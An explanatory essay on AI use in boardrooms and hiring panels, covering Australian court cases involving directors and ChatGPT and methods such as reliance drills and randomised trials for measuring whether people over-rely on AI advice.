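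Board papers in the case ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived minutes before a meeting. The non-executive directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read everything. Justice Michael Lee rejected this, saying that a board can control what it receives. Although the case did not depend on anyone's use of AI, he remarked that AI might help with the overload and that there was nothing inherently wrong with using it. He objected to a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without an agreed policy. He added, "The use of technology may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment."

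Shadow AI Watch points out that the findings against Bekier and Martin would have been the same without these passages. Such remarks are *obiter dicta*, which later courts may follow but do not have to. The case therefore did not decide that a director who reads only an AI summary breaches her duty. But given what Lee said about reading board papers, a director would be unwise to rely on the summary alone.

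The minutes mattered more than the AI. The non-executive directors did not give evidence in person, so Lee relied mainly on documents, and Australian law treats signed minutes as evidence of what happened at a meeting unless someone proves otherwise. Lee found little sustained questioning of management in the minutes, and one director's attempt to examine how Star assessed credit stood out as unusual. The directors still won because ASIC had not proved the specific failures it alleged.

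Some decisions leave even less of a record. JD Supra's *The Star Decision* describes two circular resolutions to raise the credit limits of two operators who brought gamblers to the casino. Directors approve circular resolutions on paper without a meeting, so there is no discussion to minute. A written reason from each director would then be most of the evidence that they had thought about the decision.

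*AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) wrongly describes the case as a finding against the casino's board. However, it proposes a good test for minutes, which is whether a stranger could tell the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning.

### What boards do now

Directors seem to have started using AI before their boards published rules for it. Bell's researchers checked the public board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies on 20 April 2026, and none mentioned generative AI. The directors may still have rules to follow, because many of the companies have internal AI policies that outsiders can't read. In the same month, Lloyds Banking Group in Britain announced an AI tool for its boardroom, mainly to help executives prepare for meetings.

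The 2025 surveys that Bell cites measure private use only loosely. In a British survey by the Institute of Directors, 62.5% of business leaders used AI in their work, about half of them only sometimes. That figure covers all their work, not just board papers. PwC found that 35% of 638 US directors sat on boards that had incorporated AI into their oversight role, which could mean using AI to oversee the company or overseeing the company's use of AI.

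Bell suggests that management should tell the board whether it used AI to prepare a paper, how it checked the output, and whether it considers the result reliable. In *The role of AI in corporate governance*, Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) want directors to be equally open about how they used AI to digest the papers. A board needs both disclosures because, if management uses AI to write a 300-page pack and each director uses a chatbot to reduce it to one page, the board may be discussing a document that no one has read in full.

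Bell doubts that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could rely on the business judgment rule. The rule requires her to act in good faith, have no material personal interest in the matter, inform herself as far as she reasonably thinks appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. She must have her own reasons for the decision, though they need not convince a judge. Clicking "accept" doesn't show that she had any, but two sentences in the minutes could be enough.

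Some legal scholars see the opposite risk, that directors who ignore AI tools may fail to inform themselves properly. Bell thinks that requiring boards to search everything AI could find goes too far, and that they should instead ask whether they have enough reliable information to decide.

### Outvoted with ChatGPT's help

The dispute in *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber* directly involved AI. Martin Drebber, Peter O'Connor and Drew Landes were the three directors of Lanmar, a defence consultancy with about 40 employees, and each controlled a third of the shares. In early 2025 Drebber and O'Connor became unhappy with Landes's contribution. After exchanging texts such as "I think he needs to go", they asked ChatGPT what to do.

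*When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, by Cole and Cooper, describes the resulting document, "HR problem resolution", which treated Landes as an employee. Its last step was to remove him from daily management and make him something like a passive shareholder. Neely adds that ChatGPT cited a clause of the company's constitution that did not exist. When the two presented the plan to Landes, he replied in writing that he was a director and not staff. He had identified the plan's central mistake, but they carried on.

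Over the following months they hired staff without him, shut him out of a large naval tender and told the company's bankers not to speak to him. At a meeting in May 2025 they repeatedly outvoted him, including on deferring dividends and bonuses, according to Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*.

On 10 July 2026, Justice Ashley Black of the New South Wales Supreme Court held that this was oppression, meaning commercially unfair treatment of a shareholder. Drebber and O'Connor had excluded Landes from management without offering him a reasonable way to take out his capital, and had withheld dividends the three had agreed to pay. Their later offers for his shares were unreasonable because they would have required him to hand over the shares at once and wait for much of the money. Neither side had proved what the shares were worth, so Black appointed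 a receiver to sell all the company's shares.

His comment that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law described how the pair went wrong and was not a ground of liability. Excluding Landes on the same terms would have been just as unfair if the plan had come from a management book. The texts show that the pair wanted him gone before they consulted ChatGPT, although Cole and Cooper call treating him as an employee "the ultimate catalyst for the entire dispute". ChatGPT probably influenced how the pair went about removing him. A lawyer might have told them to make a fair offer for his shares, which could have prevented the finding of oppression.

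A Delaware court dealt with a similar case in March 2026. QLS Proctor's *The price of ‘free’ legal advice* (2026) reports that the games company Krafton followed a strategy from ChatGPT instead of its lawyers' advice when it fired the leaders of a studio it had bought. Krafton, too, lost because of its own actions, which breached the purchase agreement.

The most useful lesson from Lanmar for other groups is that a majority vote does not by itself make a decision fair. Drebber and O'Connor had the votes and used them at a meeting, but the result was still unfair to the third director. A record of only those votes would also have left out the ChatGPT plan and the objection to it.

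### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for it despite having barely controlled it. This protects the system and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency. The pilots received much of the blame, although automation had shaped both the emergency and their skills.

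A panel member could be in this position if she approved a shortlist after software she did not choose had wrongly rejected the best applicant.

People usually reply that a named person must still answer for every decision, and Australian company law has a similar rule. Bell explains that directors can delegate their powers to a person but not to an AI system. Directors remain responsible for what that person does unless they had reasonable grounds to believe that the person was reliable and competent and would act properly.

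Both arguments are right, and a group can satisfy both by making a different person responsible for each part of the decision. The chair answers for the appointment, the HR officer for the software's settings, and the director of nursing for the decision to use the software. Each needs the power, time and information to do their part properly. In *Bekier*, the court punished executives who knew about serious risks and failed to report them, and cleared the directors who had relied on those executives for information. But clearing the directors took more than three years from the start of the case.

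A record of what someone with little control could not check can protect her. If it shows that nobody read 212 of the rejected files, a later inquiry has a reason to ask who gave the panel only one afternoon. But members may speak less freely if they expect a court to read a detailed record. Bell's answer is that minutes should give the main points and broad reasons but need not be a transcript. Keeping no minutes would not guarantee privacy either. Drebber and O'Connor's texts ended up in court, and Sharry and colleagues warn that a director's AI chats could too.

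### A sample record

The hospital's record could fit on one page:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Appoint Candidate B. The software recommended Candidate A, so this is an override. |
| Vote | The chair and the second member voted for B. The third member has worked with B, so she gave evidence and did not vote. |
| First judgments | Before seeing the recommendation, the chair chose A and the second member chose B. |
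| Use of AI | The software shortlisted eight of 240 applicants, summarised their files and recommended a finalist. The chair also asked a chatbot for interview questions. |
| Missing from the software's data | The staffing crisis on B's last ward |
| Checks | The second member read both finalists' full files. Two referees confirmed that B kept her ward open for three weeks during the crisis. |
| Reason | This ward is losing nurses, and B has shown that she can run one that is short of staff. The referees' account changed the chair's mind. |
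| Remaining doubt | A has managed a similar budget and B has not. The finance team will support B for six months. |
| Not checked | 212 of the 232 applications that the software rejected. The panel read a random 20 and found no mistakes. |
| Who answers for it | Chair: the appointment. HR officer: the software's settings. Director of nursing: the decision to use the software. |
| Reopening | Anyone with a new fact, or evidence that the panel broke its rules, can take it to the HR officer. The director decides. |

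## Checking whether the group was really in control

The hospital's panel overrode the software, but counting overrides can mislead a director who wants to know whether all her panels are in control. Suppose two screening panels each review 200 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and each panel overrides ten of the 200.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 10 | 1 |
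| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 95% |
| Right decisions | 190 | 172 |

Both panels have an override rate of 5%. Each would have made 180 correct decisions by following every recommendation, so the first panel's review led to ten more correct decisions and the second's led to eight fewer. A target for overrides would not help, because the second panel could meet it by rejecting even more recommendations that were correct.

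*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates, and checking the reasons for each rejection and how long reviewers spent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, says oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces. The second panel's nine needless rejections are an example of these risks.

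### What the advice changed

The over-reliance rate also includes mistakes that people would have made without the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that avoid this by using a judgment recorded before the advice:

Relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

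Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Here is an invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases:

| First judgment | AI | Cases | What happened next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Kept all 60 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switched in 12 | Relative AI reliance 60% |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Refused to switch in 7 | Relative self-reliance 70% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Kept all 10 | Not counted |

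The AI was wrong 20 times, and the person's final answer matched the AI's in 13 of these cases, so the over-reliance rate is 65%. But the advice caused only 3 of those 13 mistakes. Overall, the advice raised the number of right decisions from 70 to 79.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% and relative self-reliance barely changed. If people had simply become more willing to follow the AI, right or wrong, relative self-reliance should have fallen.

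A group needs one more step because each member makes a first judgment. Suppose two members prefer A, the third prefers B, the software recommends B, and the group chooses B. Either the software or the third member may have persuaded the other two. To find out which, members can write down their private judgments, discuss the case, take a provisional vote, and only then see the recommendation and vote again. The provisional vote serves as the group's first judgment in the two formulas. The private judgments are still useful because they can reveal that one member switches to the software's answer every time.

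Some provisional votes would change after ten more minutes of discussion, even without an AI recommendation. The group can estimate how many by sometimes holding the extra discussion without one. It should report tied provisional votes separately, since a tied group has no first judgment. If several AI systems give advice, the group can treat their majority as the recommendation, as Tsuchiya and Baba did.

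The measures leave out every case where the first judgment already matches the AI's, which was 70 of the 100 above. Agreement can still do harm by discouraging further checks. For example, a panel that has wrongly settled on a candidate might have discovered its mistake by ringing a referee, but doesn't ring because the software recommends the same candidate. To look for this, the group can record its confidence before and after the advice, and what it checked afterwards.

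The first judgment, made before people see the AI's advice, may not be independent either. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people used two AI tools to diagnose invented patients with a cold, flu or dengue fever. Each tool was right on half of the 60 cases they saw, but one had learned mostly from dengue cases and suggested dengue too often. Relative AI reliance was 0.12 with that tool and 0.55 with the other. As the trials went on, people using the biased tool also chose dengue more often before they saw its advice. A panel that has used the same software for a year may have picked up its bias in the same way, and no one could tell this from the members' private notes.

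### Planting wrong recommendations

A group can test whether it notices errors by planting some. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls this a *reliance drill*. The procedure has five steps: choosing the mistake, assessing the risk, running the drill, checking for harm, and correcting any over-reliance. The mistake should matter without being obvious. A person can write it, or a hidden instruction can make the AI produce it. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini normally answers a question about a heart condition correctly, but a hidden instruction makes it give a convincing wrong answer.

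The hospital could build a drill from 80 old applications that somebody has checked carefully, with 60 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones. One of the wrong ones might reject a nurse for lacking ward experience that is on page three of her file. Suppose a panel accepts 14 of the 20. Its over-reliance is 70%, but 20 cases are few, so the director needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval suits small samples. With p the observed share, n the number of planted errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

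[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48.1% to 85.5%. The panel may miss half of such errors or more than four in five. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* corrected about 40% of wrong advice and left about 60% uncorrected, so this panel may be no worse than they were. If the panel had accepted 70 errors out of 100, the interval would narrow to 60% to 78%. Both intervals assume that the cases are independent, which they would not be if the panel was tired all afternoon.

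The test includes the 60 correct recommendations because a panel that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The hospital should also give the same files to a second panel without any recommendations. If that panel makes 12 of the same 20 mistakes, the files are hard and the software accounts for little of the first panel's result. Hunter and colleagues use this comparison to define over-reliance, counting people as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone.

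A drill can show only how people handle the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Real mistakes found in earlier audits are better to plant than invented ones.

### Drills in live decisions

People may be more careful when they know they are being tested, so an unannounced drill during ordinary work is more realistic, but it is also riskier. Hunter and colleagues imagine doctors who use an AI to draft email replies to patients. About one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical error, and the system stops the doctor from sending any email during the drill. At that rate, collecting 20 planted errors takes about 20,000 drafts.

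Managers can avoid scheduling drills during emergencies, and doctors can suspend a drill. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

An email is easy to block, but if the software falsely reports that a finalist once failed an inspection, panel members may remember the accusation even after the organiser corrects it. The finalist also never agreed to take part. The hospital should therefore use old files for tests with planted errors, and keep such errors out of live discussions of people. It could run a live drill on something like a registration check, where the system can hold the result until a person has corrected it.

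A live drill needs safeguards. Staff should know that drills happen, but not when. Somebody outside the panel should keep a list of every planted error and confirm that none has taken effect. Straight after the drill, members should hear what happened, and the organiser should watch for damage to morale.

Hunter and colleagues model the drills on the fake scam emails that companies already send their staff for similar reasons, but they admit that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that nobody needs scam emails to do their job, whereas a drill may teach people to distrust a tool they are supposed to use. They warn that people could rely on the tool too little or switch to chatbots that nobody monitors.

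They would first warn a person who fails, then send her on a course if the problem continues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends training with cases known to be wrong, but says that overriding the system should not harm a person's career. Failing a drill should not harm it either. If a failure goes on a member's record, she is safest rejecting anything doubtful, so the hospital should report results by panel rather than by member.

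Whether drills reduce over-reliance is unknown. Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial with about 150 medical students but did not run it. They make a stronger case for using drills to measure over-reliance, which can be useful even if nobody improves.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

Another test is to switch the system off for randomly chosen cases and compare the decisions made with and without it. This requires no deception. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, for example, physicians got no AI advice on one of their first four cases, chosen at random.

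*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's decisions with and without AI recommendations in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk-assessment tool recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw its recommendation in 948 cases and did not see it in 943. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where it was visible and 69.9% of those where it was hidden. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5% figure alone could exaggerate how much the judge relied on the tool. The judge's decisions also became no more accurate. These results fit the literature covered in *Man and machine* (2026), which suggests that AI has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

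Measuring accuracy in such cases looks impossible, because nobody learns what a person held on bail would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way round this that would also work for a panel choosing nurses for a training course. The panel never learns whether the nurses it turned down would have finished. Suppose it considers 100 applicants with the software hidden and 100 with it visible:

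| | Accepted and finished | Accepted and dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Software hidden | 45 | 15 |
| Software visible | 50 | 10 |

Let G be the number of people in each hundred who would finish if accepted. Nobody knows G, but random selection makes it the same in both groups on average. When the software was hidden, the panel wrongly rejected G − 45 people and wrongly accepted 15, for a total of G − 30 mistakes. When it was visible, the total was (G − 50) + 10, or G − 40. The software therefore prevented ten mistakes per hundred, whatever G is. This calculation assumes that showing the panel the recommendation affects the nurses only through the panel's decision, so nobody should tell the nurses what the software recommended.

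The system should keep producing and storing its recommendations while they are hidden. Otherwise, the hospital could not work out how often the panel would have agreed with the software anyway.

### When people adapt to the software

Hiding single cases gives a biased answer if using the software changes how people work without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools dealt with this problem. These invented figures show how it arises:

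| Panel's experience | Software on this case | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used it | No | 70% |
| Has never used it | Yes, for the first time | 80% |
| Has used it for a year | Yes | 76% |
| Has used it for a year | No | 64% |

The software helps by ten points at first. After a year of use, the gain over never having had it falls to six points, perhaps because members check less. Members have also become six points worse at working without it. If the hospital hid the software from experienced panels on randomly chosen cases, it would compare 76% with 64% and report a gain of 12 points, twice the real gain.

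Wang and Baiocchi's remedy is to randomise people instead of cases, so that some always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. Over four quarters of a year, this takes at least eight panels: one with the tool throughout, one without it, three that start using it (one each in the second, third and fourth quarters), and three that stop using it on the same schedule. With only one panel per schedule, the results would be very imprecise, so the design suits a large hospital group better than a single committee. The Wisconsin trial randomised cases. An earlier analysis found no sign that one case affected the next, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

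Telling people that the system will sometimes give no advice can also change their behaviour. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions. Some were told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, although it skipped two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, where everybody got advice, people in this group who rated their own expertise highly accepted it 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for similar people whose AI had advised on every decision. For everyone else the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. A committee should tell members that the system withholds advice at random, so that they don't take advice as a sign of the software's confidence.

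### Shuffling the order or wording

A group can also keep the system on and vary how it presents the options. If the software rates two finalists equally, it can choose at random which to list first. Because position then has nothing to do with merit, the first name should win about half the time over many decisions. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 65 to 35 in only about one of every 285 sets of 100 decisions.

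Wording can vary in the same way. One version might use "recommended" and another "meets all the criteria", with the same facts below. In live decisions, this test is easier to defend than planting errors, provided that every version is true and none is unfair to an applicant. But it shows only whether presentation affects the decision, and a panel that ignores the order could still accept every wrong recommendation.

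### Decisions with no right answer

A budget or a shift policy has no single correct answer, so the group cannot count errors, but it can test whether the system changed the result. Suppose 40 ward teams each divide a staff welfare budget, and a random 20 of them use an AI assistant. Teams without it give an average of 24% to transport for night staff, and teams with it give 18%. An analyst can check whether chance could explain the gap by shuffling the "with" and "without" labels 10,000 times and counting how often a gap of at least six points appears. If it appears 200 times, the p-value is 0.02.

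The hospital should choose beforehand which items to compare. If it tested nine items that varied independently, it would have a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 even if the assistant had no effect. It should also compare how widely the teams' allocations vary, because teams that used to give transport anything from 5% to 40% might all give it about 24% with the assistant, and the average would not change.

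Detecting a small shift takes many groups. If transport's share of the budget has a standard deviation of 10 points across teams, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift requires about 63 teams with the assistant and 63 without. A single committee therefore cannot detect the kind of steering that the charity experiment suggested by looking at its own budget. It needs evidence from other groups, perhaps provided by the supplier, or it can examine how it reached its decision.

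*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways to measure an AI assistant's influence. One is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, which can show how much of a draft policy survived the assistant's changes. Another is how similar the texts are in meaning, sentence by sentence. A third is to follow a conversation turn by turn to see whether an early suggestion anchors later ones. None of these is conclusive by itself, since a committee can rewrite every sentence of an AI's plan and still adopt the plan.

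A record of where options came from is more useful here. If members proposed 12 options and the AI proposed 18, and the final list has two from the members and nine from the AI, then 17% of the members' options made the list, compared with 50% of the AI's. The AI's options may have been better. To check, a second group can choose from the same 30 options without knowing where each came from. The committee can also compare each member's share of the talking with and without the assistant, and see whether quieter members' options still reach the final list.

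Ibrahim and colleagues would also look at later outcomes, and count it as over-reliance when people relied on the AI and did not get the result they wanted. Outcomes are worth following, but this definition doesn't distinguish bad judgment from bad luck. If a group relied on the AI for a sensible staffing budget and the budget failed because of a flu epidemic, that would count as over-reliance.

### Why surveys are not enough

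Asking members how much they rely on the software takes far less work than any of these tests. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to such questions accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice, and about 7% of the variation in how often they used its explanations to decide.

Asking people how confident they feel is also a poor way to check whether they were in control. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new screen for checking the work of AI agents. People found errors faster with the screen and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

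Even an accurate report of how much members relied on the software's advice would not show whether the advice was good enough to rely on, which is why Raees and Papangelis separate trust ratings from measures of appropriate reliance. Surveys are still the way to learn whether members feel able to object or find the work exhausting. Interviews can also help explain a test result. For example, if the software's benefit shrinks over a year, members may have stopped checking its output or stopped reading it, and these problems need different remedies.

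### When to change or withdraw the tool

Before it runs a test, the group should decide what result would make it act, since people who like the software will find reasons to excuse a bad result. A simple rule is to weigh the mistakes that the advice corrects against those it causes. In the 100 cases above, the advice corrected 12 mistakes and caused three, a net gain of nine. But if each mistake it causes does five times as much harm as each correction prevents, the balance is 12 − 15 = −3, and the group should change the procedure or stop using the tool.

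| Test result | Response |
|---|---|
| Members catch errors alone but miss them with the software | Have them judge first, then test again |
| Members reject correct advice | Show them how often it has been right on similar cases |
| The first name on the list wins too often | Shuffle the names or remove the ranking |
| The system shifts budgets in one direction | Show members the gap and change the system unless they can justify it |
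| Decisions are no better with the software | Keep it only if it saves enough time |
| Decisions are still worse with it after changes | Withdraw it |

If members repeatedly approve recommendations that could harm patients, the hospital should suspend the software while it looks for a remedy. Hunter and colleagues also accept removing an AI as a last resort when it regularly makes dangerous mistakes that staff miss.

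Sometimes the review should be removed instead, as it already has been for the hospital's clear-cut factual checks. One sign of this is that overrides mostly introduce errors, as the second panel's did.

Withdrawing the software is also risky if members have lost the skill to work without it. In the invented example, panels that had used the software for a year were right 64% of the time without it, compared with 70% for panels that had never had it. The hospital should schedule some unaided cases every month while the software is in use, and would need to let members practise on old files before switching it off.
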